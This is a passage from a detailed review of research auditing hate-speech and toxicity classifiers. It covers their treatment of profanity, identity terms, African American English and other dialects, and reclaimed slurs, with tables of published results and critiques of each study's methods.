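A system that flagged all strong language would wrongly flag both reclaimed slurs and harmless swearing. Perspective and the two BERT models flagged 0 to 2% of the harmless sentences with profanity and 73 to 100% of the hateful sentences with profanity, so they can't have learned simply that bad words are hateful.

With slurs, the surrounding sentence seems to have mattered much less. All four systems flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones. Perspective flagged 72% of the reclaimed slurs and 66% of the hateful ones, and SiftNinja flagged 82% and 50%. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the models to some extent follow crude keyword rules, such as treating slurs as hateful.

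That rule is still too general, because the results vary from word to word. The hateful and reclaimed tests also use different selections of slurs, so their rates aren't strictly comparable. The first BERT model correctly passed 89.5% of the sentences with a reclaimed form of the n-word, but none of those with "queer" or two other anti-gay slurs. Perspective wrongly flagged every sentence with the n-word form or those two other slurs, and did better on "queer". With only 15 to 19 sentences per word, the percentages are rough, but a difference between almost all and none is unlikely to be due to chance. The results fit better with the models having learned how to treat each word separately than with their having learned one rule for all slurs.

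A model could also pass both profanity tests without understanding the sentences, by flagging swear words only when a group's name appears nearby. The hateful sentences with swearing name a group, while harmless ones such as "I wish someone could get me the fuck out of here" do not. The result also applies only to the "identity attack" score. Perspective's general toxicity score, which Jiang and Vosoughi used, was 0.95 for a tweet that cheerfully told people to "Stay the fuck at home!"

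### Five commercial services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial text moderation services: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. They had only black-box access and sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024.

They took their texts from four collections that other researchers had labelled, and balanced each one so that half the texts were hateful. Civil Comments contains fairly long internet comments, HateXplain contains short and explicit posts, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on implied stereotypes. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written sentences that are hateful without using slurs. The first number in each cell is the percentage of harmless texts that the service flagged, and the second is the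 percentage of hateful texts that it missed.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8 / 8 | 44 / 20 | 13 / 25 | 7 / 52 |
| Google | 58 / 2 | 77 / 4 | 50 / 22 | 39 / 36 |
| Microsoft | 20 / 28 | 61 / 10 | 32 / 42 | 16 / 64 |
| OpenAI | 17 / 26 | 41 / 9 | 9 / 53 | 6 / 33 |
| Perspective | 3 / 21 | 42 / 21 | 22 / 55 | 1 / 75 |

The audit's figure of 33% for the share of hateful ToxiGen sentences that OpenAI missed looks wrong. The audit also reports 70% accuracy for OpenAI on ToxiGen, which would mean that it missed about 54% of them.

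Google's service was the most prone to flagging harmless sentences. When the researchers gave it 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, 200 of them harmless, it flagged 385, including at least 185 of the harmless ones. Perspective more often missed hateful sentences in ToxiGen, but its scores separated hateful from harmless sentences better than its decisions did. It scored a randomly chosen hateful sentence higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught more hate but also produced more false positives.

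Error rates like these don't show which feature of a text caused the errors, so the researchers also swapped words. They matched 34 neutral terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant groups, then made 25,738 sentence pairs from the templates of Dixon and colleagues and 9,190 from HateXplain posts. This time they kept the sign of the score difference within each pair. Terms for LGBTQ people raised the score on every service, with an average increase of 0.24 for "gay". Terms for Latino people usually scored slightly lower than "white".

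Google's false-positive rate for Muslims had led the researchers to expect a large effect from the word "Muslim", but the swaps did not show one. The researchers suggest that related words such as "Islam", which the swaps did not change, may have caused the false positives. If so, an auditor who looked only at error rates would have blamed the wrong word.

To find which words mattered in the misclassified texts, they used SHAP, a method that hides words in different combinations and measures how the score changes. For example, an invented two-word post, "gay bakers", might score 0.7. With both words hidden the score is 0.1, with only "gay" visible it is 0.5, and with only "bakers" visible it is 0.1. Revealing "gay" first adds 0.4 and revealing it second adds 0.6, so its share is the average, 0.5. The share of "bakers" is 0.1, and together they account for the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.7. Longer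 texts have so many combinations that this part of the audit took over a million queries, though the researchers applied it only to errors in two of the collections.

Identity terms appeared often in the false positives. For OpenAI on ToxiGen, the five words that contributed most were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". Google's top fifty included 26 identity terms. The method is noisy, though, and Perspective's top five included the word "are".

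Two of the researchers then sorted 928 false positives by hand. Neutral sentences that seemed to have been flagged only for the group's name made up 27% of Microsoft's errors, 20% of Amazon's and 6% of Perspective's. Counter-speech made up 6 to 9% of each service's errors. The researchers looked at the SHAP scores when they chose a category, so these percentages do not independently support the SHAP results. They also judged 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives to be hateful.

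The hateful texts that the services missed often had no identity term. One ToxiGen sentence, for example, claims that people's worth depends on the melanin in their skin, but never names a race. Positive words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" also made the services more likely to miss hateful sentences. According to *Lost in Moderation*, the services rely too much on group names, so they flag harmless texts that contain one and miss hateful texts that don't. That is plausible, but veiled insults are hard to recognise for other reasons too, and a service might miss them even if it gave group names no weight.

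### When a swap is a bad test

All of this evidence depends on the assumption that the two sentences in a pair deserve the same score. Garg, Perot and colleagues give "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" as a counterexample. People use the first as an insult but rarely the second, so equal scores would not reflect a difference that is relevant to the policy. The researchers partly solve this by concentrating on comments that raters have already labelled harmless. A harmless comment about one group will usually stay harmless when it names another, whereas a stereotype about Jews may make no sense as an insult to Canadians. The cleanest results therefore cover only harmless comments, though a classifier must also score toxic ones.

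Swapping identity terms can also make a sentence odd. If we replace "Christians" with "Jews" in "Christians go to church", the score might change because of the oddness rather than the identity term. Longer comments are harder to handle because they may mention one group several times or several different groups. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) points out that researchers had validated earlier methods on short texts or texts with a single identity term, and proposes changing several terms at once.

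Templates avoid these problems by being very simple, but few people write "I am a gay man" as an entire comment. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan (2019) instead used real comments from Civil Comments and had people mark which groups they mentioned. The language is natural, but the comments about Muslims and the comments about Christians differ in many other ways, so the researcher is again comparing error rates.

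Fryer and colleagues tried to create matched pairs in natural language. They gave LaMDA, a Google language model, real, harmless comments and instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". It changed a comment about people who are born transgender into one about people who are born left-handed. Three of the researchers then checked whether each new version was fluent, no longer referred to the group, should have the same label as the original and kept roughly the same meaning.

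For comments about Islam, 62% of LaMDA's versions met all four conditions, compared with 84.5% of those made by word swaps and 33% of those made by deleting the relevant words. On comments about Jewish, gay and transgender people, LaMDA and word swaps did about equally well, though the researchers tried only 20 swaps per topic. LaMDA was therefore no better than word swaps at producing usable pairs, but its versions were more varied. A word list can turn "Muslim" into "Christian", but it will not produce a reference to left-handedness.

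That variety affected the results. On the usable pairs about Islam, Perspective's score fell by an average of 8 points when the comment was changed to be about Christianity, 15 points with LaMDA's versions, and 17 points when the reference was deleted. The three averages come from partly different comments, so they are only roughly comparable. But Fryer and colleagues suspect that Perspective scored every mention of religion as somewhat toxic. If so, swapping one religion for another would hide most of the effect. Comparing only "black" with "white" in the 2017 sentences would also have hidden most of the effect there.

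Every kind of rewriting leaves the auditor dependent on a list that someone chose, such as the identity terms in the templates of Dixon and colleagues or the seven groups in HateCheck. *Lost in Moderation* could not draw a firm conclusion about disabled people from its swaps because the templates it borrowed had no suitable sentences. HateCheck leaves out humour because the interviewees and earlier research did not agree on when a joke is hateful. That was sensible for a test that needs clear answers, but disputed cases are also where the criterion a classifier applies is least constrained.

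A good result on a fixed list is weak evidence. Garg, Perot and colleagues describe how a model can pass every swap test on a list if developers replace all the listed terms with the same placeholder before the model processes the text. The two sentences in each pair then get equal scores, but the model can still react to associated words, such as "mosque". Röttger and colleagues likewise warn that passing one of their tests shows only that a system lacks that particular weakness.

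In *Checking HATECHECK*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained BERT models on some of HateCheck's sentences and held back others. The models improved on identity groups and individual tests they had not seen, but not when the researchers held back a whole family of tests, such as all those on slurs. They also became worse at classifying real tweets. HateCheck includes sentences with spaces between the letters, to imitate people who try to evade filters, and all of these sentences are hateful. One model's confidence that a tweet asking for a scholarship, typed with spaces between most of its letters, was harmless fell from 98% before this training to 1% afterwards.

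## Comparing African American English with other English

Swapping a single word can show how a classifier responds to a group's name, but not how it responds to a dialect. African American English (AAE) differs from standard American English in grammar, vocabulary and, online, spelling, often all in the same sentence. Replacing "about to" with its AAE equivalent "finna" tests only one of these differences and may produce a mixture of the two dialects that nobody would write.

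Researchers compare how classifiers treat AAE and other English in two ways. Some collect real posts in each and compare how often a classifier flags them. Others rewrite the same text in another dialect and compare the scores. Real posts are natural but differ in subject as well as dialect, while a rewrite keeps the subject but may not resemble anything a speaker of the dialect would say. A gap between two collections shows whose posts are flagged more often, but a gap between two versions of one message is better evidence of what the classifier responds to. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a survey of research on bias in language software, criticizes studies of AAE for not sharing one idea of "racial bias".

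### Guessing a tweet's dialect

To compare collections of posts, a researcher needs to know which posts are in AAE, but Twitter users don't label their dialect. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) estimated it from users' locations and words in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They matched geotagged tweets to small census areas, looked up the racial make-up of each area, and averaged the figures for each user. This gave them 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users. A statistical model then learned four vocabularies, associated with white, Black, Hispanic and Asian neighbourhoods, and estimated what share of each tweet's words came from each one.

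Tweets that the model assigned largely to the Black-associated vocabulary showed spellings and grammar that linguists had already described in AAE, but some tweets are mislabelled. The model uses the author's neighbourhood as a starting guess. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (Blodgett and O'Connor, 2017) explains that a tweet can therefore score high because of its words or because of where its author lives. "On my way home" might count as AAE if the author usually tweets from a mostly Black area. Many Black Americans don't use AAE, and some people who use it online aren't Black. Age can also cause errors. The collections of geotagged tweets in *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data* (2015) differed in their users' age and gender, and a model that uses only words could mistake young people's slang for dialect.

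The model also ignores word order and can detect only vocabulary and spelling. It treats "He be working late" as four separate words, all common in every kind of English, and so misses the grammar that makes the sentence AAE. Its labels are therefore based on particular words, which complicates any attempt to separate dialect from word choice. Later studies, including *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), still used these labels, so studies that agree with one another may share the same labelling errors.

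### Five training sets from the 2010s

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, used these labels to compare five collections of tweets that researchers were then using to train classifiers. The collections ranged from 6,909 to 91,951 tweets, and each had its own categories, such as sexism, harassment or hate speech. Davidson and colleagues trained a model on each collection. The models counted words and short phrases, so they were much simpler than current classifiers.

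They selected users whose tweets drew, on average, at least 80% of their words from the Black-associated vocabulary, and a second group who met the same threshold for the white-associated vocabulary. This gave them 1.1 million "black-aligned" and 14.5 million "white-aligned" tweets. They drew samples of 1,000 tweets from each set and counted the labels the models assigned.

The table leaves out labels for racism, which almost no tweets received. The last two columns give the ratio of black-aligned to white-aligned rates among tweets that contain the n-word ending in "-a" and among tweets that contain "bitch".

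| Training set | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio | With n-word | With "bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
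| Founta | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Founta | Spam | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Most of the ratios shrink when both groups of tweets contain the same word, and a few fall slightly below 1. Some of the keyword figures look unreliable. One model reportedly labelled 99.1% of white-aligned tweets containing "bitch" as offensive and 1.5% as hate speech, which adds up to more than 100% even though each tweet could receive only one label. The error seems to inflate rates near 1%, so the ratios for spam and the ratio of 1.2 for hate speech with "bitch" can't be relied on.

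The two words explain a good part of the original gap in hate speech labels but little of the gap in "offensive" labels. The n-word appeared in about 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. The model trained on Davidson's data labelled 58% of the black-aligned tweets containing it as hate speech, and 65% of the white-aligned ones. Tweets with the word account for about 1.2 points of the 3-point gap in hate speech labels. The same calculation for the "offensive" label, with both words included, accounts for at most 2 points of the 11-point gap. The rest of both gaps may come from other swear words, harmless features of the dialect, or the topics of the tweets.

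The study doesn't show which of these is right, because nobody had checked which tweets were abusive. The percentages in the table count all flags, including correct ones, so they aren't false-positive rates. Davidson and colleagues expected more racism in the white-aligned tweets, since Black Americans are so often its targets, which would make the gap harder to excuse. That expectation is reasonable, but it doesn't tell us which group was ruder about other subjects. Davidson and colleagues also note that the dialect model may have relied on some of the words that the abuse models penalised, in which case it sorted the tweets partly by how the abuse models would score them.

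### Swear words against grammar

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to identify which parts of the dialect cause the flags. They trained two newer models, both versions of BERT, on the Davidson and Founta tweets and ran them on 50,000 tweets that had at least a 90% chance of being AAE according to Blodgett and colleagues' method. One model labelled 28% of the tweets offensive and 1% hate speech, and the other labelled 20% abusive and 5% hate speech.

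They then replaced the swear words (including the n-word) in about 6,000 tweets with milder words of similar meaning. The share that the first model labelled offensive fell from 96% to 64%. For the second model, the share labelled abusive fell from 68% to 51%, and the share labelled hate speech fell from 28% to 5%. Swear words clearly had a large effect, but the first model still gave 66% of the reworded tweets one of its two negative labels, and the second did so for 57%.

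Some of the remaining flags have ordinary explanations. Harris and colleagues checked 50 reworded tweets by hand and found that 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Some of the others still contained swearing, for example in hashtags. "Brittany dry butt" reads as an insult, so a toxicity policy might well cover it.

The replacements could also change how insulting a tweet was. "These people don't mean us no good" is less insulting than the same tweet with "bitches", so a lower score for it may be correct under the policy. A clearer example is a tweet about a stranger who "knew about her ass", where "her ass" just means "her", because neither the original nor the version with "butt" insults anyone. The first model labelled the original offensive and the version with "butt" normal.

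Bose, Pandey and Fund (2023), in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the experiment and confirmed that removing swear words reduces the flags, but the size of the reduction depended heavily on which replacements they chose. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than any of the percentages.

Harris and colleagues used a list of words and phrases to search the 50,000 tweets for four kinds of AAE grammatical construction. The percentages below are the shares of tweets that each model gave its most common negative label.

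| Tweets containing | Number | Offensive (first model) | Abusive (second model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any text | 50,000 | 28.5 | 19.9 |
| Auxiliary verbs, e.g. "we was", "finna" | 4,169 | 28.3 | 20.7 |
| Aspect markers, e.g. "he be" | 1,211 | 27.9 | 21.5 |
| Preverbal markers, e.g. "ain't" | 1,893 | 28.7 | 21.7 |
| Multiple negatives, e.g. "don't never" | 138 | 25.4 | 20.3 |

The differences are tiny. A tweet with "he be" was about as likely to get a bad label as any other tweet in the collection. But every tweet in the collection was supposed to be AAE, so the table only compares AAE tweets with each other. If a model penalised the dialect's grammar in general, tweets without "he be" could be penalised just as much for some other construction. Harris and colleagues recommend comparing each construction directly with its standard English equivalent, but they didn't do so. Their result is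 evidence against a large penalty for these particular phrases, but weaker evidence about the dialect's grammar as a whole.

### What is left after controlling for swearing

Spelling alone may affect toxicity scores. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) compares "I can't forget you" with "Cant fuhgit you". Perspective scored the first 0.04 and the second 0.24, while Detoxify scored them 0.03 and 0.76. Neither version contains a swear word or names a group. One pair proves little, and a model could have mistaken "fuhgit" for a disguised obscenity.

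Resende and colleagues tested Perspective, two versions of Detoxify and three programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. They used 500 tweets, YouTube film reviews with a single speaker, interviews with Black Americans, and interviews with white residents of Ohio. To measure African American English, they counted expressions from *Black Talk*, a dictionary with more than 1,800 entries. They then estimated how much these expressions raised the scores after allowing for parts of speech and other kinds of words, such as swear words, sexual words and internet slang.

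If we read the published coefficients as ordinary logistic ones, going from no African American English expressions in a tweet to the highest number in the sample multiplied the odds of toxicity by about 1.25 on Perspective and 1.2 on Detoxify. The same step for swear words multiplied the odds by about 2.4 and 2.6. On the version of Detoxify trained to be less biased, the expressions had a clear effect on the scores of film reviews and interviews, but not on those of tweets. The results hardly changed when Resende and colleagues reran the analysis without the texts that contained swear words.

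The weak point is the dictionary, which does not reliably identify AAE in the interviews or film reviews. The Black interviewees used 0.96 of its expressions per sentence and the white interviewees 0.97. In the film reviews, the Black speakers' videos contained 43% more of the expressions on average, but those videos were also longer, and both groups used 1.03 per sentence. Many of the entries must therefore be words that everyone uses, so a model that raises its score when they appear in the interviews or film reviews is not necessarily responding to AAE. Only the tweets show a clear difference, with 1.49 expressions in AAE tweets and 1.04 in the others. Among the tweets, the AAE label itself was still associated with slightly higher scores on all three toxicity models after all the controls, with odds 5 to 13% higher.

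They also searched for pairs of sentences with similar meanings and very different scores. In the interviews, the worse-scoring sentence contained more of the dictionary's expressions in 187 of 243 pairs and fewer in 30. In the film reviews, it contained more in 272 pairs, fewer in 209, and the same number in 87. These counts combine results from the toxicity models and the programs that judge positivity. The threshold for "similar" was fairly loose, so two sentences in a pair could share a subject without saying the same thing.

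The classifiers seem to respond mainly to swear words and the n-word, which have by far the largest effects. A smaller penalty remains when researchers remove the swearing, and it may come from spelling, slang or subject matter. Neither Harris and colleagues nor Resende and colleagues found that AAE grammar raises the scores, although neither tested it in matched sentences. "The classifier penalises AAE" therefore fairly describes who gets flagged but is misleading about which features cause it.

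### Image prompts rewritten in five dialects

Rewriting the same text in another dialect removes the differences in topic that affect all of these comparisons. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) applied this method to the filters that screen requests to image generators. Such a filter is supposed to judge what the picture would show, and a request for a skateboarder describes the same picture in any dialect.

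The researchers started with 2,400 harmless prompts, based on captions of everyday photographs, and 2,216 harmful ones from an existing test collection. A language model, GPT-5.4, rewrote each prompt in AAE, Chicano English, colloquial Singaporean English, Indian English and Jamaican English, for a total of 23,080 rewrites. The researchers ran these through three text filters: NSFW-T, a small open-source classifier; LatentGuard, which measures how close a prompt comes to a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation service. Each cell shows the percentage of harmless prompts flagged, followed by the percentage of harmful prompts flagged.

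| English | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6 / 71.6 | 3.8 / 37.3 | 0.2 / 30.0 |
| AAE | 32.4 / 88.1 | 8.1 / 52.4 | 0.1 / 26.9 |
| Chicano | 43.8 / 76.1 | 2.8 / 45.2 | 0.2 / 28.2 |
| Singaporean | 21.3 / 74.1 | 8.6 / 41.9 | 0.3 / 28.5 |
| Indian | 15.7 / 69.4 | 1.3 / 34.6 | 0.2 / 29.8 |
| Jamaican | 8.0 / 73.2 | 6.5 / 41.7 | 0.2 / 25.4 |

NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts twice as often in AAE and almost three times as often in Chicano English, but only half as often in Jamaican English. OpenAI's service hardly ever flagged a harmless prompt in any dialect, but it missed slightly more of the harmful prompts in AAE and Jamaican English. Kim and colleagues describe LatentGuard as over-flagging harmful dialect prompts, but this means it caught more of the prompts it is meant to catch. It also flagged more of the harmless prompts in AAE. No general rule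 of "flag non-standard English" fits these results, and each filter would need its own rule.

### The typing-error control

A filter trained mostly on standard English might react badly to any text that looks strange. To test this, Kim and colleagues used a program to add typing errors to each standard prompt, swapping, deleting and replacing letters until the result was as similar to the original as the dialect version was. They measured similarity with CLIP, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that two texts can be compared and given a score of at most 1. They ran the program five times on each prompt and averaged the results.

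In one example, a prompt for a picture of a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 on NSFW-T. The AAE version scored 0.92, while a version with typing errors such as "skatpark" and "trik" scored 0.04. The two versions were about equally similar to the original, with CLIP similarities of 0.76 and 0.75 respectively.

Across all harmless prompts, typing errors changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate by less than half a point, while the AAE rewrites raised it by 17 points and the Chicano ones by 28. The strangeness that CLIP measures therefore can't explain why NSFW-T flags these rewrites. Typing errors raised LatentGuard's false-positive rate by 3.1 points and AAE raised it by 4.3, so most of the AAE increase may be a reaction to unfamiliar text. On harmful prompts, however, AAE raised LatentGuard's flagging rate by 15 points, while typing errors lowered it by about 4. OpenAI's service missed 3.1 points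 more of the harmful prompts in AAE and 1.2 points more with typing errors, so the dialect accounts for about 2 points of the AAE increase.

Kim and colleagues also argue that the filters don't penalise unfamiliar grammar, because Indian English made almost no difference to NSFW-T. But they describe Indian English as keeping most of standard grammar and differing mainly in vocabulary and pronunciation, so it is a poor test of the effect of unfamiliar grammar.

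The control also doesn't rule out informality as a cause of the higher scores, because the rewrites made the sentences more casual and misspelling "trick" doesn't. In the AAE version of the skateboard prompt, "dynamic jump trick" became "doing a sick jump trick and stuff". A Chicano version of a railway picture has lights "all glowing and stuff", and its score rose from 0.15 to 0.93. White teenagers also say "and stuff", so the phrase isn't specific to either dialect. The researchers had another model translate every rewrite back into standard English, and an automated judge found the same content in 98.5% of cases. This is good evidence that the scenes stayed the same, but it wouldn't reveal added slang, because the translation back would remove it.

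No speaker of any of the five dialects wrote or checked the prompts, and Kim and colleagues don't claim that the prompts represent how anyone talks. AAE generated by a language model may exaggerate some features of the dialect and leave out others. The audit shows that NSFW-T reacts strongly to GPT-5.4's version of AAE, but it doesn't show how the classifier treats people who speak the dialect.

### From the filter to the picture

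To test whether dialect also affected the images, the researchers ran the prompts through an older image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Without safeguards, it produced about equally harmful images in every dialect. They then added PromptGuard, a safeguard that attaches a fixed safety instruction to the prompt in numerical form. They counted an image as spoiled if it matched the standard English prompt much less well than the unguarded image did, a measure that can't distinguish censorship from a change of style. PromptGuard spoiled 20% of the harmless images requested in standard English and 44% of those requested in AAE. It also spoiled 40% of those requested in Indian English, which had barely affected NSFW-T. A safeguard that works on the image as it forms spoiled 1% or less in every dialect.

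They also trained their own filters, on the same base model as NSFW-T, to see whether a lack of dialect examples could produce the problem. When the filters were trained only on standard prompts, their false-positive rates on dialect and standard prompts differed by 11.5 points on average, though this gap varied a lot between training runs. When dialect versions made up 1% of the training prompts, the gap fell to about 0.1 points. Nobody had labelled a dialect as harmful in either case, so a filter can learn to treat dialect as a sign of harm because its training data lack examples of it.

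The gap may have been unusually easy to create and to close. GPT-5.4 had written the harmless prompts as strings of keywords about lighting and lenses, while many of the harmful ones were ordinary sentences. Filters trained on balanced data classified almost every prompt correctly, which suggests that they could separate the two collections by style. If a filter relied on photographic jargon to identify harmless prompts, a rewrite in any dialect that changed "indoor candid food portrait" to "inside the house" would make it more likely to flag the prompt.

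Speakers of African American English (AAE) could write the same requests in their own words, alongside a third version in casual standard English. If NSFW-T flagged the casual version as often as the AAE version, its unwritten criterion would be informality, and it would penalize anyone who writes informally, including AAE speakers.

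## Reclaimed slurs: community judgments and overturned removals

Jigsaw's definition of toxicity does not mention dialect, so an auditor who objects to how a classifier treats African American English has to argue from what the definition implies. Some policies are more explicit about reclaimed slurs. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bans slurs but lets people use them "self-referentially or in an empowering way". If Meta removes a post in which a gay man proudly uses a slur for himself, it contradicts its written policy.

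Suppose Meta counts "queer" as a slur, and a woman captions her wedding photo "Two happy queers". An exception in Meta's policy allows this caption, and the policy would also allow "Two happy women". If Meta removes only the first version, a gap in the policy can't explain the difference. But someone still has to judge whether the woman's intention is clear enough for the exception to apply. *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation, quotes this condition: "If the intention is unclear, we may remove content."

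### Drag queens and white nationalists

Early research on this subject tested models whose makers had promised no such exception. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) examined Perspective, software that scores toxicity. They drew on linguists' work on "mock impoliteness", the playful insults that help some LGBTQ people cope with hostility. Later researchers picked up their finding that Perspective rated tweets by contestants on *RuPaul's Drag Race*, a television contest for drag queens, as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists.

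The comparison reflects poorly on Perspective, but the drag queens and white nationalists were not writing about the same things. A white nationalist can argue for racial separation without using rude words, and a drag queen may use several to greet a friend. Perspective's definition of toxicity covers rudeness, with no exception for friends who welcome it, so the scores may have followed the definition fairly closely. The comparison is better evidence that toxicity is a poor measure of hatefulness than that Perspective applied an unwritten rule.

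Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, varied the slur and the supposed author of a tweet while keeping the rest of the wording fixed. They started with 3 million tweets by about 3,000 people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They picked tweets from this set that seemed to use a slur harmlessly but Detoxify had scored as highly toxic. Replacing the slur with a blank gave them 109 templates, such as "Dear GOD I wish I had another ___ coworker". They filled the blanks with eight slurs, ranging from "queer", which many people now accept, to words that remain taboo.

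Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the sentences, two per sentence. They answered once assuming the author belonged to the group the slur targets (an in-group author) and once assuming the author did not (an out-group author). The instructions largely determined the answer for in-group authors. They listed nine kinds of harm that only an out-group author could commit, including using a slur pejoratively and attacking a minority. Under them, an in-group author could do harm only by making someone reasonably fear injury or by defending an oppressive system. The labels therefore reflect the researchers' definition of harm as well as the annotators' judgment.

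Dorn and colleagues then tested five language models. Some prompts included the author's identity, and some also told the model to reason step by step, but the results improved only a little. The models' errors therefore can't be explained only by their not knowing who wrote the text.

The models did worst on sentences that showed signs of an in-group author, where no large language model had an F1 score above 0.24. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful texts that the model flags:

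F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model's F1 score depends partly on how common harmful texts are, so a low score does not show how often the model flags harmless ones. Suppose that 5 of 100 texts are harmful, and a model flags those 5 and 30 of the other 95. Its precision is 14%, its recall is 100% and its F1 score is 0.25. If 50 of the 100 texts were harmful and the model flagged all of them plus 16 of the others, its F1 score would be 0.86. The false-positive rate is about 32% in both cases. Given the definition, harmful texts were presumably rare among the sentences with in-group authors, which alone would lower the scores. Detoxify had also already rated all the original tweets as toxic, so the sentences can't show how often classifiers misjudge reclaimed slurs in general.

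### Three slurs and 21 annotators

Dorn and colleagues used the judgments of a few gender-queer people as the standard. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested whether such a standard exists. (The letters stand for "if you know, you know".) They studied the n-word, the b-word ("bitch") and the f-word, which here means the slur for gay men. They recruited annotators from the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities through three organisations: Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML. Of 54 people who applied, 21 completed the task, each for a $45 gift card. Six annotated the n-word, six the f-word and nine the b-word. (One passage in the study swaps the last two numbers, but the counts of labels support these.)

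The researchers collected about 12,000 posts from X, formerly Twitter, and added examples from existing collections. For each slur, they chose 100 posts that Detoxify had rated either highly toxic or not toxic on its identity-attack measure. Annotators saw the text without the author's profile. They recorded whether the slur was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory, whom it targeted and in what context it appeared. They then said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech, first if the author was in-group and then if out-group.

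Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for anything lower. Researchers usually consider 0.80 high. The percentages in the table come from the study's label counts and exclude missing answers.

| | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: is the slur reclaimed? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
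| Agreement: is it derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Agreement: report an in-group author? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Agreement: report an out-group author? | 0.24 | 0.25 | -0.06 |
| Would report an in-group author | 29% | 41% | 24% |
| Would report an out-group author | 56% | 56% | 54% |

Despite these very low scores, the annotators often agreed with each other. For the n-word with an in-group author, 24% of the answers favoured reporting. Two people answering at random at that rate would agree 63% of the time. An alpha of 0.17 means that actual agreement was 17% of the way from that chance rate to 100%, or about 70%. For an out-group author, any two annotators agreed only about 47% of the time.

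Alpha can also be low when annotators follow very firm rules. Suppose three annotators would report every outsider who uses the n-word and the other three would report none. Each would be perfectly consistent, but alpha would be negative. The scores don't show whether the annotators were unsure about individual posts or had different rules.

Chance and colleagues interviewed seven annotators, including a trans person who didn't reclaim the f-word because they felt it belonged more to gay men who are not trans. By that view, this annotator was an outsider, although the study counted them as in-group. Two people gave opposite labels to a post about women wanting "a lemonade moment" because one recognised a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Some of the posts weren't about people, including a few that used the b-word for a dog and others that used a short form of the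 f-word that means a cigarette in Britain.

There were so few annotators, nearly all with some connection to AI research, that the percentages can't represent the views of whole communities, and Chance and colleagues don't claim they do. But a sample doesn't have to be representative to show that members of a community disagree.

### Perspective's scores for the same posts

For each post, Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's identity attack score with the share of annotators who would report the post. If three of six annotators would report a post that Perspective scored at 0.8, the gap would be 0.3. The researchers then averaged the gaps for each slur.

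| | f-word | b-word | n-word | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap, in-group author | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Average gap, out-group author | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Perspective came closer to the annotators' answers about out-group authors, mostly because of the n-word. Chance and colleagues conclude that Perspective is calibrated as though people who are not Black wrote the n-word posts. The averages fit that description, but they don't show that Perspective could identify which of those posts an outsider should not have written. The annotators split almost evenly on out-group authors, and Perspective scored no n-word post below 0.40. Two sets of scores near the middle will have a small average gap even if they rank the posts differently.

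The lower limit of 0.40 is more informative because it suggests that the n-word raises the score whatever surrounds it. Chance and colleagues did not replace the word and score the posts again, so the n-word posts may have scored higher because they were nastier overall. Their annotators' judgments give little support to that explanation, since they were no more inclined to report n-word posts than posts with the other two slurs. But different people judged each slur, and their standards may have differed.

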